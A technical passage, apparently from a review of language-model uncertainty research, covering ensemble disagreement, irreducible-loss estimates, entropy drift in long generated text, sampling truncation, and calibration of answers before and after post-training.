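A larger spread is not always a better measure of ignorance. Adding a reward for disagreement to the training of late copies more than doubled the spread, but it also made the members' individual predictions worse, which cancelled 93 to 106 percent of the benefit. Most of the added disagreement came from new errors.

### What depends on the estimate of irreducible loss

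The spread and its exponents come directly from the models' predictions and do not involve the irreducible loss, E. The shared error depends on E because it is the pool's loss minus E.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated E, the irreducible loss, by assuming that it is the same for all five families of public models on this text, and that spread and shared error each follow a power law within a family. They tried many values of E, refitted the shared-error curves for each, and kept the values that fitted nearly as well as the best one. The best value was 0.317 nats per byte (0.46 bits), and the acceptable range ran from 0.260 to 0.352. They then lowered the upper limit to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model they tested, had reached that loss, and no model can have an expected loss below E. The range covers only the uncertainty within this method, so E could lie outside it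 if the loss curves bend differently at larger sizes.

For the strongest models, the choice of E makes a large difference. If E is 0.317, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has 0.016 nats per byte of reducible loss left. If E is 0.260, it has 0.074, more than four times as much. For the Delphi models, E also determines how quickly the visible share grows:

| Assumed E (nats per byte) | Visible share at 447 million parameters | Visible share at 9.7 billion parameters |
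|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The share grows for every value of E from 0.260 to 0.334, though only barely at the lower end. The trend would reverse only if E were below 0.204 for Delphi, and at still lower values for the other public families, down to 0.144 for the Qwen pairs. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the share grows, but how fast is uncertain. The finding that larger models have less epistemic uncertainty does not depend on E, because E cancels out when two models are compared on the same text.

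The researchers also checked the trend without a common value of E. They used a stronger model in place of the true distribution, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the Qwen pairs, and measured the members' divergence from it. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families they tested. However, the stronger model is also ignorant of some things. As the members approach it in ability, they diverge from it less even where both are ignorant, which could exaggerate the rise.

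### Two interpretations of shrinking disagreement

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, warns that disagreement between neural networks may shrink as they get wider, even where they have learned little. The argument starts from groups of independently trained models. If each group averages the predictions of many models, all groups approach the same average, though the models inside each group disagree as much as before. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may work like such a group, with many internal parts whose differences average out before they reach the output.

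Kirsch tested this on image classifiers, not language models. One experiment trained ensembles of ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, their accuracy stayed about the same while their disagreement shrank, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing. The gap in average disagreement between clothing and digits fell from 0.188 for the narrowest networks to 0.100 for networks 128 times as wide. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network, and their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. This fits the idea of hidden diversity, though Kirsch notes that it does not prove that averaging causes the disagreement to shrink.

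Even when disagreement is smaller, it can still be useful for ranking images. The AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen clothing image shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen digit, rose slightly with network width, from 0.824 to 0.848 (0.5 is guessing). However, a fixed disagreement threshold chosen for narrow networks would miss more unfamiliar images in wide ones. Explicit groups of models gave a less favourable result. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into fewer, larger groups, disagreement between groups became gradually worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

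In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) mostly varied the amount of training data. In many of their tests, measured epistemic uncertainty fell as a power of the number of training examples. They conclude that even a very large dataset is typically not enough to make this uncertainty negligible, so methods for measuring it remain useful.

The results for model size are mixed. In vision transformers, disagreement fell with size, with exponents below 0.2. In ResNets, an older kind of image network, it rose with size under one method of generating varied predictions but not under another. The two language experiments varied only the amount of data. Disagreement stayed flat when a pretrained model was fine-tuned on more examples, and generally fell when GPT-2 was trained on more modular arithmetic problems.

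Both papers divide uncertainty in a standard way. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. When both members give "Sweden" a probability of 0.5, this method counts the full 0.693 nats as aleatoric, although the answer is certain. Rosso and colleagues found that the supposedly aleatoric part often fell as they added training data. More training data cannot reduce real randomness in the images, so the measure probably included ignorance that the members shared.

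Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore argue that such results describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. Like Kirsch, they find that disagreement shrinks as models grow. Kirsch compares disagreement in wide and narrow networks and concludes that disagreement may understate larger models' ignorance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare disagreement with the reducible loss, which shrinks even faster in language models, and conclude that ensembles reveal a growing share of the reducible loss that remains. Both conclusions can be right, because the fall in log loss shows that ignorance fell in language models, while accuracy hardly changed in Kirsch's digit experiment, so there is little sign that ignorance fell there along with disagreement.

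Training one larger model is also usually a more efficient way to reduce epistemic uncertainty than training an ensemble. In most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparisons on ordinary text, the larger model had a lower loss than an ensemble with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. The main reason to train several models is to find out where they disagree.

### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

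*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable* uses a more capable model to address the problem of shared ignorance. If a small model is uncertain about a token and a much larger one is confident, the small model's uncertainty is probably epistemic. If both are uncertain, the researchers treat the uncertainty as roughly aleatoric. They then tested whether the small model's internal state already contains information about which case applies.

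The main experiments used a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters as the small model and one with 30 or 65 billion as the large model. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the large model could not have memorized it. The researchers selected tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and aleatoric if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They left out all tokens in between. They also balanced the two classes, including by the preceding token, so that a classifier could not succeed by learning, for instance, that almost anything can follow a full stop.

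On these tokens they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations and predicts the label. It never sees the large model's output. AUC here is the chance that the probe ranks a random epistemic token above a random aleatoric one:

| Small and large model | Test text | Linear probe (AUC) | Small model's entropy alone (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.54 |
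| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Computer code | 0.79 | |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | European Parliament proceedings | 0.81 | |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | |

The entropy scores are low partly by design, since all the tokens have similar entropy. They confirm that entropy alone cannot distinguish the model's ignorance from randomness in the text. The small model's activations, however, contain much of the information needed. The probes were trained only on Wikipedia but still worked fairly well on code and parliamentary debates, so they had not merely learned patterns specific to encyclopedia articles. An ensemble of 14 LoRA-tuned copies of the small model reached at most 0.71 on Wikipedia. This is expected because the copies share nearly all of their training, so it is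 not a fair test of independently trained ensembles.

The high scores also depend on leaving out the ambiguous tokens. When the researchers included them and split the tokens at 1 bit of large-model entropy, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from about 85 to 75 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent because the test sets were balanced, which ordinary text is far from being.

Another method needs no large model or labels. It shows the small model the prompt followed by one of the model's own candidate answers, then repeats the prompt. If the uncertainty is epistemic, the model should tend to copy that answer, and the entropy of its prediction should fall. If many continuations are possible, seeing one should change the prediction little. A small transformer trained on artificial questions copied the answer it was shown when the question had a fixed answer and ignored it when the answer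 was random. The method was weaker on real text, with an AUC of 0.71 for LLaMA 7B judged against the 30B model. For Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, it was close to guessing.

The main objection is that the large model also has gaps in its knowledge, so a fact that neither model has learned gets the label "aleatoric" even though a better model could learn it. Memorization causes the opposite error, because a large model that has memorized a random passage will be confident about it, and the small model's justified uncertainty will count as epistemic. The paper acknowledges both problems. The probe predicts whether a particular larger model would be confident, which is narrower than whether the answer is knowable. That prediction can still reveal errors that an ensemble of small models would miss because all its members make them.

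Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the approaches directly. For each context, they used a stronger model to estimate how much reducible loss the smaller models had, then tested how well three scores predicted it. The table gives R² for the largest models they tested in each family. A negative value means that a score did worse than always predicting the average:

| Family and largest size | Ensemble spread | One model's entropy | Probe on internal state |
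|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide C4, 598 million | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen pair, 14 billion | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Spread was the best predictor in all four families, though it left about half or more of the variation unexplained. The probe's poor results do not refute the earlier study, because this probe had to predict an exact amount instead of choosing between two well-separated classes. It was also trained on only 1,152 contexts, whereas the earlier study drew on a collection of 18.5 million Wikipedia tokens.

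In the small byte-level models, entropy predicted better than spread at every size. A likely reason is that most of a weak model's uncertainty comes from ignorance, so its total uncertainty is a fair guide to what it has not learned. With E at 0.317, reducible loss makes up 52 percent of the log loss for Delphi models with 447 million parameters, but only 29 percent for those with 9.7 billion. As perplexity falls, a larger share of the entropy comes from randomness in the text, so high entropy becomes a weaker sign that a model lacks knowledge.

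## Uncertainty over long generated passages

The recalibration and ensemble tests all scored models on human-written text. When a model generates a long passage, its context soon consists mostly of its own output. Errors can build up, and a model that is well calibrated on human text can become much more uncertain on its own text.

### Entropy calibration

A language model is entropy calibrated if its average entropy on text it generates equals its log loss on human text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, introduced the comparison. In both averages below, p̂ is the probability that the model gives to a token after the tokens before it:

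average of −ln p̂ on the model's own text = average of −ln p̂ on human text

A model with a perplexity of 20 on human text should also be choosing among the equivalent of 20 equally likely options when it writes. Its text tends to be incoherent if its entropy is higher than this and repetitive if it is lower.

A fully calibrated model's log loss equals the average entropy of its predictions when both are averaged over human-written contexts. Entropy calibration instead averages the entropy over contexts the model generates. The test is weak in one respect, because it compares only two overall averages. A model that ignores the context and always predicts each word's overall frequency passes it.

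### How small errors add up

Suppose a model matches the true distribution of text, except that at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random tokens. On human text, this flaw raises its loss by at most about 0.001 nats per token. When the model generates 1,000 tokens, it has a 63 percent chance of switching by the end. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an entropy of 10.8 nats. If normal text has an entropy of 3 nats, the average entropy at the last token is 7.94 nats, which raises the perplexity from 20 to about 2,800.

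Braverman and colleagues use a model of this kind to show that their limit on the drift can't be much tighter. The limit is:

|log loss − entropy| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

Here ε is the reducible loss per token, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. The formula applies to a model mixed with a small share of completely random text, which keeps its probabilities from getting too close to zero.

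The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity can differ between two distributions. The limit grows with the square root of the KL divergence between them. Each token adds ε to the divergence between human text and the model's text, so the divergence over T tokens is about Tε. The bounded quantity is the total loss on a text, which is at most about T ln M. Multiplying this maximum by √(2εT) and dividing by T limits the difference in average loss to roughly √(2εT) × ln M per token.

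The gap can never exceed the expression in brackets, which is the highest loss per token that the mixed model can have, so the formula is informative only while the square root is below 1. With a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token, the square root stays below 1 for about 50 tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats, and at that level the formula barely limits the gap even for a single token. A low test perplexity therefore guarantees very little about long generated passages, so researchers have to measure the drift.

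### Drift in early neural models

Braverman and colleagues had four models continue passages of human text. They sampled over 500 continuations from the models' full distributions and measured the entropy at the 700th word. AWD-LSTM is the recurrent network from the Penn Treebank comparison, and Google Billion Words is a large text collection.

| Model | Training text | Test perplexity | Perplexity on its own text | Increase (nats) |
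|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

GPT-2 had the lowest test perplexity and the largest drift. The two models trained on Google Billion Words had almost the same test perplexity, but one drifted more than twice as much as the other. The models differ in design and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. GPT-2's test perplexity is also a proxy, measured on *New York Times* articles because OpenAI had not released its own test text.

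### Why calibrated next-token predictions can still drift

Next-token calibration is measured on predictions that follow human text. Generated contexts come from a different distribution, and after a few odd word choices they may be unlike anything in the training data. Training lowers the loss only on human text, so it doesn't directly correct the model's behaviour in these contexts. High entropy in these contexts may even be reasonable, since the next word is hard to predict once a passage has stopped making sense. In that case the error came earlier, when the model gave slightly too much probability to a token that led to the incoherence.

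Such an error can add very little to the log loss. Braverman and colleagues prove that an ideal correction for a gap of g nats per token would lower the log loss by at least about g²/(2 (ln M)²). If GPT-2's gap of 0.95 nats held throughout a text, the guaranteed improvement would be only 0.004 nats, enough to lower its test perplexity from 23.7 to 23.6. A large drift is therefore compatible with the tiny calibration errors found in the recalibration tests.

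In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) present more direct evidence that models become less accurate after reading their own mistakes. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They edited the earlier answers to control how many were wrong. They scored only whether the model made the latest addition correctly, so an earlier wrong total did not count against it. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history was correct.

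Larger models still completed more turns before making a mistake. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering were not affected by errors in the history. The experiment measured accuracy instead of entropy, but it changed only the history, so it separates the effect of past errors from the effect of a long context.

### Drift in models of up to 72 billion parameters

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether scale reduces the drift, using 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, stories from the WritingPrompts forum and solutions to programming problems from CodeContests, with 5,000 examples per dataset. For each example, the model received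 128 tokens of human text, plus any accompanying prompt or problem, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens.

The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly over the course of a passage, while the entropy of generated text rose steadily above it in every model family. On Wikipedia and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but on code it rose more slowly in large models.

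For each model, Cao and colleagues subtracted the average log loss from the average entropy to get the calibration error. They fitted this error as a power of model size. An exponent of zero means the error does not change with size, and a negative exponent means it shrinks as models grow.

| Text | Exponent, Llama 2 and Pythia | Exponent, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Fall in error per tenfold increase in size |
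|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | about 0 | about −0.13 | none for the older families, 26% for the newer |
| WritingPrompts | about 0 | about −0.13 | none for the older families, 26% for the newer |
| CodeContests | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | 37% for the older families, 55% for the newer |

With an exponent of −0.13, increasing model size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters cuts the error on prose by about half. With an exponent of −0.35, the same increase cuts the error on code by 82 percent. For comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size lowered Qwen2.5's reducible loss on web text by 40 percent. So on prose, larger models improve more at predicting human text than at staying stable when generating their own.

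The difference between older and newer families may come from training data. Cao and colleagues suggest that developers of newer models add a late stage of training on cleaner, less varied text. Of the four families, only Pythia has public training details, so outside researchers can't check this. Some of the fits also use few models, with only three sizes for Llama 2.

### The rare-token model

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a simple model of how passages go wrong. Human text contains so many rare words and ideas that a language model must assign some probability to things it has hardly seen. Occasionally it generates one of them and then cannot continue the passage well.

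In their simplified version, the training data consists of m tokens drawn independently. The i-th most frequent token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so rare tokens make up more of the text when α is small. The model then generates tokens at the rates it saw in training. If it produces a token that occurred only once in training, it derails, and its entropy is higher by a fixed amount C from then on.

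Let q be the chance of derailing at each step. While qt is small, the average entropy at step t is:

entropy at step t ≈ normal entropy + q × t × C

For example, with q = 0.0002 and C = 5 nats, the entropy is about 0.5 nats too high by step 500. The calibration error is proportional to q, so the effect of scale depends on how fast q falls with more training data.

The chance q is the share of the training tokens that occurred exactly once. These are mostly tokens with a probability near 1/m. Since probability falls as 1/i^α, such tokens have ranks near m^(1/α), and their number grows at the same rate. Dividing by the m training tokens gives:

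q ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

As the training set grows, tokens that were rare become familiar, but new rare ones appear. If α is close to 1, they appear almost as fast as the old ones become familiar. Cao and colleagues measured α from the word frequencies in each dataset:

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Data needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | 0.089 | no amount is enough |
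| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | 10 billion times as much |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about 1,000 times as much |

The last column is calculated from the exponent. With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error by a factor of 10 takes 10^(1/0.10) = 10^10 times as much data, while with −0.33 it takes 10^(1/0.33), or about 10^3 times as much. To compare these predictions with the measurements, the researchers assume that training data grows in proportion to model size.

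The theory correctly predicts a large difference between prose and code, and its exponents are close to the measured ones. The value for WikiText-103 shouldn't be taken literally, because the derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary, for which the probabilities can add up to 1 only if α is above 1. Word frequencies also can't explain why two model families have different exponents on the same text. Only one of the three datasets is code, so the match could also reflect some other difference between code and prose, such as how far dependencies reach. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proposes that errors accumulate less in code because each token depends mostly on nearby ones, while dependencies in free prose reach much further.

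### Truncated sampling and instruction tuning

Most users never see the full drift, because the software that picks tokens usually avoids unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering the temperature keeps every token but shifts probability towards the likely ones. The table shows what this does to a calibrated prediction over four tokens:

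| Sampling | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.142 | 1.142 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.55, 0.29, 0.12, 0.03 | 1.052 | 1.153 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.53, 0.32, 0.16, 0 | 0.993 | infinite |

Both methods lower the entropy and raise the log loss. Top-p makes the loss infinite because it gives the fourth token a probability of zero, and people do sometimes write that token. The higher loss reflects a real drawback, since the model can no longer produce the full variety of human text.

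Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05. The calibration error reached zero at a similar temperature for small and large models. This may explain why people still use about as much truncation with large models as with small ones, even though the large ones write better.

Strong truncation can reverse the drift. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) generated text with the smallest GPT-2. With a low k or p in top-k or top-p sampling, perplexity fell as the text grew longer and the model began to repeat itself. With high values, perplexity rose and the text became incoherent. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) also found that entropy usually fell as a text went on, in both base models and assistants. They sampled with top-p at 0.9 and measured the entropy of the truncated distribution,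 whereas Cao and colleagues measured the full one, so the two results don't conflict. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a text with random tokens, the entropy jumped and then fell again as the model continued.

Instruction tuning also lowers entropy. Yang and colleagues measured the effective number of options per token (the exponential of the entropy) and found it 2 to 5 times lower in assistants than in their base models. At the start of an answer, it could drop from 12 to 1.2. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, like a lower temperature, raised the log loss on human text. In the Qwen2.5 family, both effects were stronger in larger models, and the largest had too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception, with a larger calibration error after tuning, but the researchers suspect a fault in its tokenizer settings. An assistant's long, coherent answers are therefore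 not evidence that scale has eliminated the drift in its base model.

### Whether a model can be stable without a higher loss

Theoretical work suggests that next-token training does not inevitably cause drift. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) attributes drift to imperfect learning, such as problems with a model's design or optimization. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that training on log loss can avoid the build-up of errors if some setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution. If none does, efficient training methods can reduce the build-up only to a limited extent.

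Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a related result for recurrent networks in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. If a checking program flags the model's k-token continuations more often than human ones, and the two rates differ by d, then some adjustment of the model would lower its log loss by at least d²/(4k) per token. A large enough network that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore produces text that no checker of limited size can distinguish from human text. However, the loss must be minimized very precisely. For a difference of 10 percentage points over 100 tokens, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.000025 nats per token, which would be hard to detect in practice. The network's size grows moderately with k, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially.

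A model can also be corrected after training. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of every possible text to the power 1 + a, rescale the results to add up to 1, and choose the a that gives the lowest log loss on human text. At that value, the slope of the loss with respect to a is zero, which happens exactly when human text and the corrected model's own text have the same average log-probability, so the corrected model is entropy calibrated. Its log loss can't be higher than before, because a = 0 leaves the model unchanged. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 tokens.

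Ordinary temperature avoids that sum by adjusting one token at a time, but it ignores where each token leads. Cao and colleagues propose a correction that looks ahead. For each candidate token it computes a score, and the scores then determine the new probabilities:

score = (1 + a) × ln p̂(token) − a × expected entropy of the rest of the text after that token

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and the expected entropy of the remaining text is 100 nats after the first and 102 nats after the second. With a = 0.1, the correction raises the first token's probability to 0.55. This makes the model less likely to pick tokens that tend to lead to higher-entropy text, even if they seem fine when it picks them.

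The researchers prove that this procedure brings entropy close to log loss without raising log loss. If the predictions of future entropy are off by at most δ on average, and the slope of the loss at the chosen a is at most s, the remaining error is at most about 2δ + (1 + a)s per token. The proof assumes that a program can learn to predict future entropy accurately from a manageable amount of data. As written, the procedure also needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, which comes to 50 million predictors for a 1,000-token text.

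A version by Braverman and colleagues that looks only one token ahead takes much less compute. On AWD-LSTM, it lowered the perplexity of long generated text by almost 20 points, a little over half of the gap between 93.1 and 58.3.

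## Confidence in answers to questions, before and after post-training

When a base model answers a question directly, its confidence usually matches its accuracy, even if the model is small. After post-training, the two often no longer match, and the confidence an assistant states in words can stay close to 100 percent whatever the model's size.

### Multiple-choice questions

Next-token calibration carries over most directly to multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer can be a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They labeled the options with letters, such as "(A) Barack Obama" and "(B) George Washington", and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option. The four models shared a design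 and a training method, so differences between them mostly reflect size.

In almost all cases, the larger models were better calibrated. On BIG Bench, a collection of varied tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell as model size increased, and it fell further when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest model was also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks, so a model could be well calibrated on tasks where its accuracy was low.

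These results depend on the question format. Without the list of options, a model would have to divide its probability among many correct wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can answer from a full list just by comparing the options with each other, but to use "none of the above" properly, it has to judge whether each option is right.

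### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer open questions, then showed it each question with its answer and asked whether the answer was true. Without solved examples, the probability the model assigned to "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Answers with a probability above 50 percent were right much more often than the average answer, and this advantage grew with model size.

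Larger models also face a harder version of this task. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, probably because a larger model's mistakes are more plausible.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict, before writing anything, whether they would answer a question correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct answers as the target. The table shows results for the largest model. AUC is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher prediction than one it usually can't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a prediction and the outcome, so lower is better.

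| Test questions | AUC, trained on trivia only | AUC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

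The first four rows are the four training tasks, so the maths word problems were new in both cases. The model trained only on trivia was good at ranking easy arithmetic questions above hard ones, with an AUC of 0.928, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the model trained on all four tasks. Its probabilities were wrong, mostly because they were too low. On new tasks, both ranking and calibration generally improved with size, but calibration often remained poor even in the largest model.

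### How to measure semantic calibration

A model can also answer an open question in many ways that mean the same thing. Semantic calibration is the calibration of the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by a team at Apple, measures it in four steps:

1. Show the model five solved examples and a question, and sample 50 answers from its full distribution.
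2. Group the answers by meaning, with the help of another language model where simple text matching is not enough.
3. Take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.
4. Check whether the largest group's answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France 50 times, giving Paris 35 times, Rome 10 times and Berlin 5 times. Its confidence is the share of answers that give Paris, which is 70 percent, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent.

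Like ordinary ECE, this measure is limited because it checks only the most common answer. It also has some sampling error. If the true share of "Paris" answers is 70 percent, the share among 50 samples will typically be off by about 6 points.

### Why next-token training can calibrate whole answers

Developers do not train base models to report confidence in whole answers, so semantic calibration needs an explanation. The Apple team extends the link that Błasiok and colleagues proved between calibration and the lack of an easy correction. Suppose a model's confidence in its most common answer is 70 percent on many questions, but that answer is right on only 60 percent of them. One correction would multiply the probability of every wording of the most common answer by 0.6/0.7, and the probability of every other answer by 0.4/0.3. This would change the average log loss per answer by:

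−0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023 nats

The team proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction based on its confidence lowers its log loss. This holds for any way of grouping answers, including by meaning. If such a correction is easy to learn, the model should already have learned it from training on log loss.

The difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time, so it has to start applying the correction at the first token. Let g be the chance that the finished answer will be "Paris" if it begins with a particular token. The correction multiplies that token's probability by:

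g × (0.6/0.7) + (1 − g) × (0.4/0.3)

| First token | g | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.86 |
| "It's" | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| "Rome" | 0 | 1.33 |

"It's" keeps its probability because many different answers can follow it. To make these adjustments, the model must have information, before it writes an answer, about which answers it is likely to give, but it doesn't need information about which one is correct. The model could plausibly have this information for a question about a capital city, but this is much less plausible for a maths problem that takes a page of working, since it may reach different results on different attempts.

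The team fully proved only the link between calibration and corrections. For the rest of the explanation, it proved weaker statements and gathered experimental evidence. In one experiment, it trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the distribution of each model's final answers to maths problems. Where the add-on learned to predict this distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. The poor results came from models that reasoned step by step, and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

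### Six set-ups and the effect of size

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* covers Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. It tests base and post-trained models, with three styles of answer, on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. It uses chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the answer, only for the maths problems.

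| Model | Style of answer | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Well calibrated |
| Base | Full sentence | Well calibrated |
| Base | Chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Word or phrase | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Full sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained | Chain of thought | Underconfident on school maths, overconfident on competition maths |

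Only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. The underconfidence with chain of thought comes partly from how the method defines confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but confidence in it is 60 percent. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100 percent but confidence is far lower.

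The team used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often do not publish how they trained their models. Among base models that answered directly, accuracy and calibration error were not correlated. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, which left little room for improvement.

Larger models can still be less uncertain, because a calibrated model that is right more often also has higher confidence on average. The same pattern holds for single tokens, where nearly all of the fall in log loss comes from a reduction in missing information.

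Kadavath and colleagues did find better calibration in larger base models, but on multiple-choice questions. The two findings are compatible, since small models may handle lettered options worse than direct questions. Pooling many model families could also hide a trend within each family.

### The Brier score and calibration across model families

The choice of score can also decide whether more capable models look better calibrated. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. For calibration, they compared language models' accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, with two scores:

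Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

RMS calibration error = √(average of (accuracy at a given confidence − that confidence)²)

In the Brier score, the outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and the average covers all options. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error is similar to ECE but gives large gaps more weight. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with accuracy. A positive figure means that more accurate models had better scores.

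| Models | Accuracy and Brier score | Accuracy and RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base language models | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| Chat models | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| Image classifiers | 98.5% | 15.2% |

By the Brier score, calibration improves almost perfectly in step with accuracy, while by RMS calibration error the two are barely related. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score for a model's top guess into two terms:

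Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Both averages use the accuracy at each level of confidence. The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The other, called refinement, is small when a model is nearly always right or when its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Three invented models, each with the same confidence on every question, show how refinement can dominate:

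| Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 99% | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.049 |

Only the model with 50 percent accuracy is perfectly calibrated, yet it has the worst Brier score. The Brier score includes refinement, the squared-error counterpart of irreducible loss plus missing information, so it has the same weakness as perplexity. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing ways to calibrate one model but consider it misleading for comparing different models.

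A correlation near zero with RMS calibration error does not prove that size has no effect, however. The models came from many families, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and a trend within each family can disappear when they are pooled. Here is an invented case with two families of three models:

| Family | Accuracy from small to large | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
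| First | 40%, 50%, 60% | 4.5, 3.0, 1.5 |
| Second | 60%, 70%, 80% | 6.5, 5.0, 3.5 |

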